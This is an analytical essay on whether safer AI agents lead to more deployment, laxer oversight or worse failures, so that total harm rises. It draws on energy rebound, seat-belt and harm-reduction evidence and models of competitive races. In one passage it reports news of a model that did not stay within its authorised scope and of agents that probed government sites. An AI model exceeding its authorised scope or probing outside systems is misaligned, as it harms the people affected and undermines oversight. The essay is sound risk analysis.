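A developer with rivals has another reason to trade safety for performance, because a rival that does so may take its customers. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in an August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of their model with Trager, explains it with a curve showing the best performance a firm can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a firm that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But firms can also move along the new curve, trading safety for performance, and competition can lead them to do so until the safety benefit is gone.

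A contest much simpler than the working paper's model, with invented payoffs, produces this result. Two firms each choose a level of performance. The total hazard is the sum of the two levels divided by S, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1 to a firm, losing is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. In equilibrium, each firm chooses a performance of S/6, so the hazard is one third and the chance of survival is 72 percent, whatever the value of S. If S doubles, both firms double their performance, and the risk and each firm's chance of winning stay the same.

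In this contest, survival depends more on how much firms care about winning than on the state of safety research. If losing were worth 0.9, firms would care less about winning, and the chance of survival would be 95 percent at every S.

The working paper's model includes a "performance boundary", beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. If the boundary in the small contest is 1, the firms reach it at S = 6. Raising S from 3 to 6 doesn't improve survival, but raising it from 6 to 12 increases survival from 72 to 85 percent. Competition may therefore cancel out a small safety gain, while a large one may still improve survival.

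Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies don't care about safety. Such companies already operate at the boundary, so they cannot respond by taking more risk, whereas a fairly careful company operates below it and might become less careful. The model does not account for safety techniques that might also help researchers push the boundary outwards. Companies at the boundary could then take more risk and offset some of the safety gain, though probably less of it than firms far below the boundary would.

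The model predicts that safety gains can reduce risk in at least three more cases. The first is a technique that does not scale with performance, for the reason already given for Trammell's model. The second is an improvement that only the leading firm receives. In the small contest, if one of two equal firms becomes six times as safe at any given performance, it pulls ahead and each firm gains less from a little extra performance. Survival rises from 72 to 80 percent, but would return to 72 if the other firm received the technique too. The third is helping the laggard when the leader already operates at the boundary and so can't respond by raising its performance.

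That second case counts against the view that developers should share safety research, but not conclusively, because the contest leaves out the danger of one firm becoming dominant and the chance that the firms will reach an agreement.

### Can safety research raise total risk in a race?

In Trammell's model with a positive k and no ceiling, every safety gain increases total risk. Modeling Cooperation, the group behind the tradeoff model, considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. It finds that total risk rises only if the improvement scales to all levels of performance and the winner of the competition depends on performance through one particular formula, and it calls both assumptions "quite restrictive." Less has to go wrong for the benefit of a safety gain to be lost entirely without total risk rising.

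*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft by three of the working paper's five authors, also finds a backfire, using a different model. Two states race to use a risky technology. Each can wait for more knowledge, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it has. A disaster is the worst outcome for both. Losing the race is less bad, and how bad depends on the "enmity" between them.

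In one of their examples, the well-understood version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, and enmity is fairly low. If the most powerful version's risk is above about 20 percent, neither state uses it while one is ahead. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind still waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level. Below about 17 percent, both use it throughout. Engineers who cut the risk from 18 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Further cuts reduce the overall risk only when the risk per use is already below about 17 percent.

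The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. States in the race choose among a few versions, so a slight safety improvement can lead a state to make a much riskier choice, just as it can when customers' adoption limits are clustered. The improvement in the example also applies only to the most powerful version, and this kind of safety work is the most likely to backfire in Trammell's model. Stafford and colleagues prove their result for evenly matched states within a certain range of parameters and rely on numerical calculations for the case with a leader. They also assume that the states settle on the least risky equilibrium, which real rivals may not do.

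In the model, greater enmity between rivals never makes a disaster less likely, but it does make safety research more reliable at reducing the risk. Bitter rivals use the most powerful version even when the risk is high, so a safety gain reduces their caution less.

Later papers by members of the group examine other causes of risk. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. Cheaper computing power can make them safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance scales faster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), by a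 different team, finds that with enough competitors, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices varied with their position in the race, not with the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. This fits the frustrated laggards in Stafford and colleagues' model, who cut corners because they have little other chance of winning. It fits risk compensation less well. If people hardly respond to the level of risk, lowering it should not make them much more reckless, and most of the safety gain would remain. We don't know how far this applies to companies, which have boards, lawyers and months to decide.

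### Are developers holding back?

The main objection to Trammell's argument is that it assumes safety worries are keeping C far below its ceiling. If they aren't, there is little restraint for safety work to relax. A reader who made this objection in 2024 saw no such restraint at the time and thought developers might never show any before they succeeded or failed, in which case safety work is simply good. The reader added that much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that the one developer who underestimates them will go ahead anyway.

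Trammell largely agreed about 2024. He also said he didn't know how large an effect risk compensation was for AI, and that in most fields it probably cancels only part of a safety gain. Even a large response takes time, and risk is lower until the developer has adjusted. But he expected restraint to become more common. Developers give up little by being careful with systems that are neither very capable nor very dangerous. If a system promised enormous benefits and carried a large risk, they might hold back a great deal, and a safety gain would then reduce their restraint by more.

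Some developers showed more restraint in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late that month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of Anthropic's riskier training. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

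The shelved model is the closest match to Trammell's theory. For that release, OpenAI behaved like the developer in the table at S = 1, who chooses a C of zero. If engineers fix the fault and OpenAI then releases the model, use will rise from zero because of a safety gain. OpenAI also tied training to safety. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. So safety work can now determine whether a developer goes ahead, which is the condition the objection said was missing.

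This is still far from showing that safety work backfires. The August pauses lasted weeks, which suggests that safety concerns had not slowed these companies much. The measures mostly affected training and unreleased models, so they provide little evidence about how much customers use the models already on sale. Some of the pauses also followed incidents that may have led the companies to raise their estimates of the risk. Measuring ε would require estimating how much extra deployment the safeguards caused.

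Competition may also limit how much one company can reduce risk by slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months at a pace chosen jointly for all three. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less than if all three adopted it.

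Gan also tests what happens if every laboratory must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, but can still choose how much goes to research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, so the extra safety work helps despite the race. Under the joint pace it would be about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate, and the size of the gap depends heavily on it. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Gan argues that each laboratory therefore still gains as much from going faster.

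## What if harm does not grow in proportion to the number of actions?

The threshold of one for the deployment elasticity, ε, is based on the assumptions that firms respond to a safety gain only by changing the number of actions, and that twice as many actions do twice as much harm. Either assumption can fail. Firms may check a more reliable agent's work less carefully, or give it jobs in which mistakes do more harm. Agents can also affect one another, so that doubling their number more than doubles the harm. Total harm can then rise even if ε is below one.

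To allow for this, split the failure rate, p, into two parts. Let f be the model's own failure rate before any checks, and let u be the share of its failures that the checks miss, so that p = f × u. Let harm also grow in proportion to N raised to a power γ. Leaving out a constant,

H = N^γ × f × u × h

(This γ has nothing to do with the γ that describes how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.) Because u depends on how firms use the model, reliability now means 1/f, the average number of actions per failure of the model itself. ε is the percentage rise in N that a one percent rise in 1/f causes, and ε_u and ε_h are the corresponding rises in u and h. Taking logarithms as before, total harm rises if

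γε + ε_u + ε_h > 1

No single response has to be large. If γ is 1, ε is 0.6, ε_u is 0.3 and ε_h is 0.2, the sum is 1.1, so a one percent gain in reliability raises total harm by 0.1 percent. Suppose the company in the opening example has a model that fails once in 100 actions and checks that miss one failure in 100. Its developer then doubles the model's reliability:

| | Before | After | Elasticity |
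|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day (N) | 1 million | 1.52 million | 0.6 |
| Model's failure rate (f) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | −1 |
| Share of failures that checks miss (u) | 1.00% | 1.23% | 0.3 |
| Harmful failures per day | 100 | 93 | −0.1 |
| Average harm per failure (h) | $500 | $574 | 0.2 |
| Harm per day | $50,000 | $53,600 | 0.1 |

There are fewer harmful failures than before, but each does more harm, so daily harm rises by 7 percent. Someone who accounted only for the extra use would have expected a 24 percent fall.

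An analyst who estimates p from reports of actual harm has already counted the failures that got past the checks, so they shouldn't add ε_u again. In the example, p falls by 38 percent rather than by half. Measured against 1/p, the elasticity of use is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86.

### How checks thin out

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* makes the same split between f and u, and works out how much automation a firm would choose. More automation saves labour but lets more failures through. The paper shows that the cheapest level of automation rises as failures become rarer, so u rises with reliability.

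The paper doesn't estimate how much u rises, but a small example shows that less checking can cancel a safety gain completely. Suppose each review of an action costs 15 cents and catches half the errors that reach it, and each error that gets through costs the firm $80. The firm adds reviews as long as the next one saves more than 15 cents.

| Model's failure rate (f) | Reviews per action | Share missed (u) | Failure rate after checks (p) |
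|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 400 | 0 | all | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 800 | 0 | all | 1 in 800 |

The first two improvements cut the cost of an action, including reviews and failures, from 50 cents to 20 without making anyone safer. The lower cost gives the firm a reason to run more actions. A better model lowers p only once there are no reviews left to drop.

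The paper's main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The paper assumes that tighter oversight would have cut the chance of such a fault doing harm from 90 to 15 percent, and puts the expected loss at about $74 million. These inputs are guesses. The model also treats f as independent of automation, although the paper acknowledges that a system that handles more decisions may encounter more unusual cases.

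A reviewer often decides how carefully to check, and the employer can't see the effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a reviewer who earns more when the final result is correct. Careful checking affects the result only if the AI made a mistake, so the reviewer gains less from it as mistakes become rarer. If the bonus for each correct result is fixed and the burden of effort follows a simple formula the paper uses for illustration, the share of errors the reviewer catches is proportional to the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI errs once in 10 cases and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors, which leaves 1 wrong result in 100. If the AI's error rate halves, the reviewer catches only 45 percent, and wrong results rise to almost 3 in 100. The AI's error rate has to fall to about 1 in 90 before the results are as good as they were originally.

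The employer could pay more, but Yin and colleagues prove that under linear payments for accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate as that rate falls. The required pay also grows without limit under more elaborate payment rules that depend only on accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier found a version of this problem, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the "Human-AI Contracting Paradox". Yin and colleagues propose planting errors at a fixed rate and paying a bonus for catching them. The reward for care then doesn't depend on how often the AI errs, so u need not rise.

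Effort can also drop suddenly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who must decide how hard to work before knowing whether the AI will succeed. In one case, full effort costs the worker a fifth of what the finished task is worth. As long as the AI fails more than 20 percent of the time, the worker does the whole task and the AI's failures do no damage. If the failure rate falls from just above 20 percent to 19 percent, the worker stops, u rises from zero to one, and 19 percent of the tasks fail.

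*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In its model, a worker divides limited time between projects, and a better AI raises the pair's total output as long as the worker judges the AI accurately. Output can fall if the worker overrates the AI. But when output rises, it does so because the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them, which can produce more failures as well as more successes. The result therefore doesn't show that total harm falls.

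Over time, people may lose the skill to check the AI's work at all. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people keep their skills partly by dealing with the AI's failures. The rarer those failures are, the more cases people must handle unaided to stay in practice. In radiology, where the AI is good, the paper puts this at more than nine in ten cases. A department is unlikely to accept that, since it would lose most of the labour savings the AI was meant to provide.

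All of these results come from models, and none provides a measured value of ε_u. They agree more on the direction than on the size, which ranges from zero (with planted errors) to well above one. Data on how often users approve agents' actions one by one could help narrow this range.

### How severity rises

Severity can rise because firms tend to give agents their riskiest work last. In the earlier example with shop search, medical notes and diagnosis, the average ε_h was 1.4, which would have caused backfire even if use had not grown.

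Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a more general reason for severity to rise. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she might then die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk, letting systems become more powerful before they fail.

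Their argument has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
- If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

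Some arithmetic (not theirs) shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an AI system's power grows by one unit a year, a failure does damage equal to its power at the time, and the system then starts again from zero. If the chance of failure is 20 percent a year, the first failure comes after five years on average and does 5 units of damage. If engineers halve the chance, it comes after ten years and does 10 units. Failures are then half as frequent but do twice the damage, so ε_h is one and long-run harm stays the same. If damage grows with the square of power, halving the chance quadruples the average damage and doubles long-run harm. If power instead stops growing after ten years, halving the chance raises the average damage only from 4.3 to 6.3 units, so long-run harm falls.

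Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. In one, optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve, much as it is harder to hit the centre of a dartboard than the board, while doing damage requires no such precision. They also argue that even if safety and danger stayed in balance on average, a temporary lapse would do more damage the later it came. These are reasons for doubt, but the paper supports them with analogies rather than data. The required pace may also be less extreme than it sounds, because, as before, expected damage only has to shrink by some constant percentage a year for the total over all time to stay finite.

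A second reply is that mitigation can limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a net below the climber would. This lowers h directly. Cappelen and colleagues respond that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and may also delay failure until the system is more powerful. They concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so climbing with them could be a good idea even though she gets higher.

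The third reply, which they call holism, is that the first failure is the wrong thing to minimise. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack worse, because that attack is now on the town, but obviously you should save it. They answer that nobody can be that certain of the later disasters, and that preventing small accidents might attract investment and bring a final catastrophe forward. The second point is about ε, since it depends on how much safety increases development.

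I find the third premise the weakest for AI as a whole.

The argument doesn't hold for measures that stop a system from gaining power. A LessWrong post on the paper, *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, objects that the central safety measure under discussion is a pause, which would be like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the possible consequences of their argument. The argument applies only to safety measures that delay failure without making it less severe and leave the system free to grow more powerful in the meantime.

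### When agents affect one another

If every agent deals with every other, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. But the effect on the threshold for ε depends on how many of the agents in a pair must be faulty for harm to occur:

| Cause of harm | Harm grows with | Threshold for ε |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty agent acting alone | N × f | 1 |
| One faulty agent affecting any other agent | N² × f | 1/2 |
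| Two faulty agents meeting | N² × f² | 1 |

In the middle row, γ is 2. If reliability doubles and use grows by half, harm rises by 12.5 percent, whereas it would fall by 25 percent if γ were 1. In the last row, a safety gain counts twice because it makes both agents less likely to be faulty, and the threshold returns to one. If each agent interacts with a fixed number of others, the number of pairs grows only in proportion to N.

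Contagion can produce the middle row. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a fault that starts in one agent and spreads along random connections. The outcome depends on the number of connections per agent times the chance that the fault crosses each one. If this product is below one, the fault reaches a few agents, however large the fleet is. If it is above one, the fault can reach a fixed share of the fleet, about 80 percent when the product is 2. A larger fleet then has more starting faults, and each can spread to more agents, so harm grows as N² × f. Dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits how far a single fault can spread, and if segment size stays fixed as the fleet grows, γ returns to one.

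Agents can also copy one another without spreading a fault. Nagaraj and Lee find that total harm doubles if each agent passes on half of the average harm around it. Because harm doubles at every fleet size, this effect alone does not change γ or the threshold.

In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which some agents spread harmful information to manipulate the price. They counted a run as a collapse if the information spread widely and either prices or trading conditions were severely disrupted. With 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50 percent when 4.7 percent of them were harmful. With 2,000 agents, it took only 2.2 percent, although the number of harmful agents needed rose from about 5 to 44. A market with 3 percent harmful agents would therefore probably survive with 100 agents but collapse with 2,000.

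This doesn't mean that γ is 2 or that the threshold is one half. Zhang and colleagues also found that a fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger market. Their main fitted equation implies that severity rises by about 0.8 percent when the market grows by one percent and the harmful share stays the same, and falls by about 1.6 percent when that share falls by one percent. They measure severity relative to market size, so if the money lost at a given severity grows in proportion to the number of agents, γ is about 1.8. But the threshold for ε is roughly 0.9, because harm also responds more than proportionally to the harmful share. These numbers are only illustrative, since the simulation covers 30 days of one kind of manipulation and simple rules control most of the agents. Doubling the number of connections per agent made collapse possible at lower harmful shares, while making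 agents more inclined to follow others had little effect.

### Shared failures and heavy tails

Copies of the same model tend to have the same faults, so they may fail together. This makes bad days worse without necessarily changing the average. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, there is about one failure a day. If they always fail together, there are 1,000 failures on one day in 1,000 and none on the others. Both cases average one failure a day, so if each failure costs $500, the expected harm is $500 a day in both.

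The fleets differ greatly on their worst days. Over the worst one percent of days, the fleet whose agents fail together averages 100 failures a day. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents averages out independent failures but not this kind of risk. But this difference between the fleets does not affect whether a safety gain raises H.

Whether failures happen together matters if damage grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures, for example because repair teams can handle a few at a time but not hundreds. If damage grows with the square of that number, the fleet that fails together causes about 500 times as much expected harm as the fleet whose failures are independent. Its harm also grows as N² × f, so the threshold for ε falls to one half.

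Heavy-tailed severity is a different matter. It means that a few enormous failures account for most of the damage. If the average damage per failure is finite, H is still N × p × h and the threshold is still one. In extreme cases the average is infinite. For example, if the chance that a failure costs more than x dollars falls only as 1/√x, the typical total grows with the square of the number of failures. Suppose reliability doubles. If use triples, there are 1.5 times as many failures and the typical total is 2.25 times as high. If use grows by only half, failures fall by a quarter and the typical total falls by 44 percent. The heavy tail magnifies the change in both directions, but the total still rises only when N × p rises. (Real damage has some upper limit, so the true average is finite, though a short record of incidents may give little idea of it.)

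### Learning from failures

More use can also make each action safer, because developers see more failures and fix their causes. Suppose f falls by 20 percent each time use doubles, on top of any gain from safety research. Harm then grows as N to the power 0.68 instead of in proportion to N, and the threshold for ε rises from 1 to about 1.5. If research doubles reliability and use triples as a result, harm rises by 5 percent instead of 50 percent.

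Cappelen and colleagues discuss learning as a form of holism. A climber who breaks an ankle may learn more than one who suffers a minor fall, so a worse first failure could prevent later ones. They reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But this assumes that one climb doesn't affect the next, which is false if climbers learn. Their stronger reply is that AI may change faster than people and organisations can apply the lessons.

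Learning also takes time, whereas a firm can triple its use of agents in a week. Harm may therefore rise at first and fall later, once developers find and fix the new faults. They can fix only the failures that someone detects and reports, so less thorough checks let more errors through and also slow learning.

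## How large has the response been where it has been measured?

Researchers have measured how people respond when cars become more fuel-efficient or safer, and when a drug becomes less dangerous. In most of the careful studies, this response cancels only part of the gain. The estimates in which it cancels the whole gain come mainly from national statistics, where cause and effect are hardest to separate.

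For a small gain, rebound equals the deployment elasticity, ε, so a 20 percent rebound in driving corresponds to an ε of 0.2.

### Driving and household electricity

Gillingham and colleagues looked for studies of driving and household electricity that could separate cause from coincidence. They favoured experiments and studies that follow the same households or regions over time. In rich countries, a one percent rise in the price of energy generally cuts its use by 0.05 to 0.40 percent. If people respond to efficiency as they do to prices, direct rebound is 5 to 40 percent, and most of the studies fall between 5 and 25. Some of their selected estimates are:

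| Place and period | Activity | Response to a 1% change in price |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1975–1980 | Petrol use | 0.21 to 0.34% |
| United States, 2001–2006 | Petrol use | 0.03 to 0.08% |
| Canada, 1990–2004 | Driving | 0.08% |
| California, 2001–2009 | Driving new cars | 0.23% |
| Germany, 1997–2009 | Driving | 0.46% |
| Connecticut, 2011 | Household electricity | 0.12% |

Germany's figure may be high because petrol costs more there and public transport is better, so people can more easily leave the car at home.

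These estimates cover short and medium periods. Gillingham and colleagues expect a stronger response over longer periods, when people can also change their jobs and homes. But they put little trust in the existing long-run estimates, nearly all of which rely on strong statistical assumptions.

A few studies observed people who received a more efficient machine, instead of using price changes as a stand-in for efficiency gains. In one field trial, households with new washing machines washed about 0.06 percent more clothes for each one percent fall in the cost of washing. Some of even this small increase may have come from the new machines being larger and gentler. In the Mexican appliance programme, new air conditioners raised electricity use, and new refrigerators lowered it by only 7 percent, perhaps because many of the refrigerators were bigger than the old ones.

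Even if firms and drivers are equally sensitive to total cost, firms could respond much more to safer agents than drivers do to better fuel economy, because fuel is a small part of what a trip costs. On the US figures cited earlier, the driver's time is worth more than six times as much as the fuel, so fuel makes up at most a seventh of the two combined. If people drive 0.1 percent more when fuel costs fall by one percent, they would drive about 0.7 percent more if the whole cost fell by one percent. For an agent whose failures account for two thirds of the full price, the same sensitivity gives an ε of 0.47. If people instead drive 0.25 percent more when fuel costs fall by one percent, ε is 1.17, which is above 1, so a safety gain backfires.

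This calculation is rough because it leaves out the cost of the car and assumes that drivers treat time like money. But the loss share, φ, clearly matters a great deal, and a rebound figure for cars is of little use for agents unless it is adjusted for φ.

### Whole economies

Efficiency gains also affect prices, wages and growth, and household studies can't measure these effects. Gillingham and colleagues don't expect total rebound to exceed 60 percent in most cases, though they call this a subjective assessment. The 60 percent consists of 30 percentage points for people's own responses, 25 for the fall in energy prices and 5 for economic growth. They see little support in existing research for backfire and think the attention it receives is largely unwarranted.

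Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. The average varied with the method:

| Method | Studies | Mean rebound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable general equilibrium models | 21 | 58% | Results depend heavily on assumed parameters |
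| Other macroeconomic models | 4 | 62% | The structure of the model can decide the result |
| Statistical analysis of past data | 4 | 104% | Efficiency gains are hard to isolate |
| Growth accounting | 4 | 46% | The measure of efficiency hides part of the rebound |

The two reviews differ more in tone than in substance. Both are compatible with a rebound of 50 to 60 percent, and both draw on simulations by the economist Terry Barker and his co-authors. Most of the general equilibrium studies modelled gains of 20 percent or less, and for gains that small, a rebound of 55 percent corresponds to an ε of about 0.55. After a tenfold gain, the same ε would produce a rebound of only 28 percent.

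### Why the methods disagree

A computable general equilibrium model is a set of equations for an economy's industries, households and markets. Researchers fit it to a country's accounts, raise energy efficiency in some industries, and compare the result with a run in which efficiency stays the same. The second run estimates what would have happened without the efficiency gains, which can't be observed in historical data, but the answer depends on numbers the researchers have to assume.

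For example, one such model found a rebound of about 30 percent for the UK, while another found more than 130 percent for Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to electricity exports. Scotland sells a lot of power to England and Wales, so it can expand production when its costs fall. In the UK model, the rebound for electricity was 21 percent if the supply of labour was fixed and 47 percent if it could grow. Nearly all of these models assume the efficiency gain is free, although a costly gain would usually cause less rebound.

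Growth accounting has a different problem. It measures efficiency by energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per unit of output. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, explains that energy intensity already includes most of the rebound. When better engines lead firms to use energy in place of labour, intensity falls by less than efficiency has risen. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7 and energy makes up 10 percent of costs, the formula from Saunders's work gives a rebound of 78 percent, but 70 of those percentage points are already included in the change in intensity. An analyst who mistakes that change for the change in efficiency counts only the other 8 points.

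Magazzino (2026), in *Energy Efficiency Gains and the Rebound Effect*, cites this confusion as one reason evidence on European households remains limited. Reports of harm from AI agents have a similar problem, because they already reflect any loosening of firms' checks.

A statistical model's structure can also produce an odd result. One study of 55 countries estimated a rebound of 90 percent in the short run and minus 36 percent in the long run, which would mean that people eventually saved more energy than engineers had predicted. Stern traces this to how the model handles time. It multiplies the short-run effect by about 13 to get the long-run one, so an initial saving of 10 percent of the predicted amount grows to 136 percent.

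### The estimates near 100 percent

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2021), in *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions*, tried to avoid most of these assumptions. They used monthly and quarterly US data on energy use, energy prices and GDP, and treated any fall in energy use that prices, GDP and past values could not explain as an efficiency gain. The initial fall represents the saving engineers would expect, and rebound is the share of that saving that later disappears. They estimated a rebound of about 100 percent after four years.

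Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) extended the method to account for many other influences on energy use. They found a rebound of 78 to 101 percent after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US.

Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, used US data from 1976 to 2024 and let the relationships between variables change over time. In his main results, median rebound was 68 to 87 percent after one year and 94 to 100 percent after three. He found backfire mainly in the 1990s, when energy prices were falling and the economy was growing quickly, but the evidence for it is thin. Three years after an efficiency gain in July 1990, the median estimate was 100.2 percent, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 96.5 to 104.2.

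These three studies use closely related methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. All three assume that the unexplained fall in energy use is an efficiency gain. But a mild winter also lowers energy use, and that effect wears off without anyone responding to greater efficiency. Stern, who co-wrote the first two studies, accepts that it is easy to question whether the first identified an efficiency gain at all.

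Santetti's version has a further weakness because he removes the long-run trend from energy use and studies the fluctuations around it. Removing the trend almost guarantees that these fluctuations fade, and he counts the fading as rebound. If better engines lowered energy use permanently, the saving would become part of the trend he removed.

Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin used a different kind of model, one of economic growth. They fitted it to US data for 1960 to 2011 and found a rebound of 102 percent. Stern thinks this is probably the most credible calibration so far. But efficiency in the model can improve because equipment becomes cheaper, and cheaper equipment raises energy use whatever the parameters are, so backfire from that source is as much an assumption of the model as a finding.

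Together, the energy studies suggest that ε is well below one for direct responses and perhaps 0.5 to 0.6 for whole economies. They don't rule out a value near one, but nobody has shown convincingly that such a value is typical.

### Road safety and motor racing

Drivers can respond to a safer car by driving further or less carefully. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, made the best-known claim that these responses cancel the benefit. In the 1960s, US regulators began to require seat belts, padded dashboards, steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, and other devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them.

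Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what the death rate would have been without safety regulation. The actual rate up to 1972 was about as high as he predicted, so he concluded that the offset was virtually complete. His figures over time suggested fewer deaths inside cars, but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. We would expect this pattern if drivers who felt better protected took more risks.

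The conclusion depends on his prediction, and small changes to the statistical model can alter it considerably. Critics also objected to his treatment of motorcyclists, whom the new standards for cars did not protect. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, Crandall and Graham (1984) used a longer run of data and found some signs of riskier driving, but concluded that regulation had still saved many lives.

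Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, had a better source of comparison because US states introduced seat-belt laws in different years. They could compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not. The laws increased seat-belt use, which reduced deaths among people in cars. If belts had made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this.

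They did find that belts saved considerably fewer lives than the US road safety agency had estimated. That alone doesn't show risk compensation, because the agency may have overestimated how well belts protect people in ordinary crashes.

These studies mostly concern how carefully people drive each mile. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is how carefully a firm checks each action, so the findings are more relevant to ε_u, the rise in the share of failures that checks miss, than to ε. A safer car might lead people to drive further even if they drove as carefully as before.

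Motor racing offers clearer evidence of risk compensation because drivers know what protects them and researchers can compare individual races instead of relying on national totals. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers in NASCAR, an American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but this offset only part of the safety benefit. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' is racin'*, found more accidents after NASCAR began requiring head and neck restraints in 2001.

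Racing teams, however, hire drivers partly for their willingness to take risks, and an aggressive move can win a race, whereas reckless driving saves a commuter a few minutes at most. The racing results are therefore a better guide to developers who compete for a large prize than to a company that uses agents to process invoices.

### Drugs and tobacco

In *Drug War Heresies*, MacCoun and Reuter (2001) distinguish the harm done by each use of a drug from the total harm it does, which corresponds to H. Needle exchange is the most familiar test of whether safer use leads to more use. These programmes give people who inject drugs clean needles in return for used ones, which reduces the spread of HIV. Opponents feared that this would encourage people to inject, but evaluations have generally found no increase in drug use. One plausible reason is that infection is only one of many drawbacks of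 injecting drugs, and probably not the main reason most people avoid it, so the loss share in the price model is small.

Kozlowski, Strasser and colleagues (2001), in *Applying the risk/use equilibrium*, calculated how much use of a tobacco or nicotine product would have to rise to cancel out a fall in the risk to each user. If the risk falls to a tenth, the number of users has to rise tenfold, which matches the break-even condition derived earlier.

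Suppose 20 percent of adults smoke, and all of them switch to a nicotine product with a tenth of the risk. Even if every other adult started using it too, there would be only five times as many users, and total harm would be half of what it was. If the product had half the risk of cigarettes, total harm would return to its old level once 40 percent of adults used it. A large safety gain is therefore much harder to cancel than a small one, because the population limits the number of users.

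AI agents have no comparable limit. A company can run thousands of agents, and each can take many more actions than it does now. Computing power and the supply of useful work restrict growth, but they allow far more than the fivefold increase in this example.

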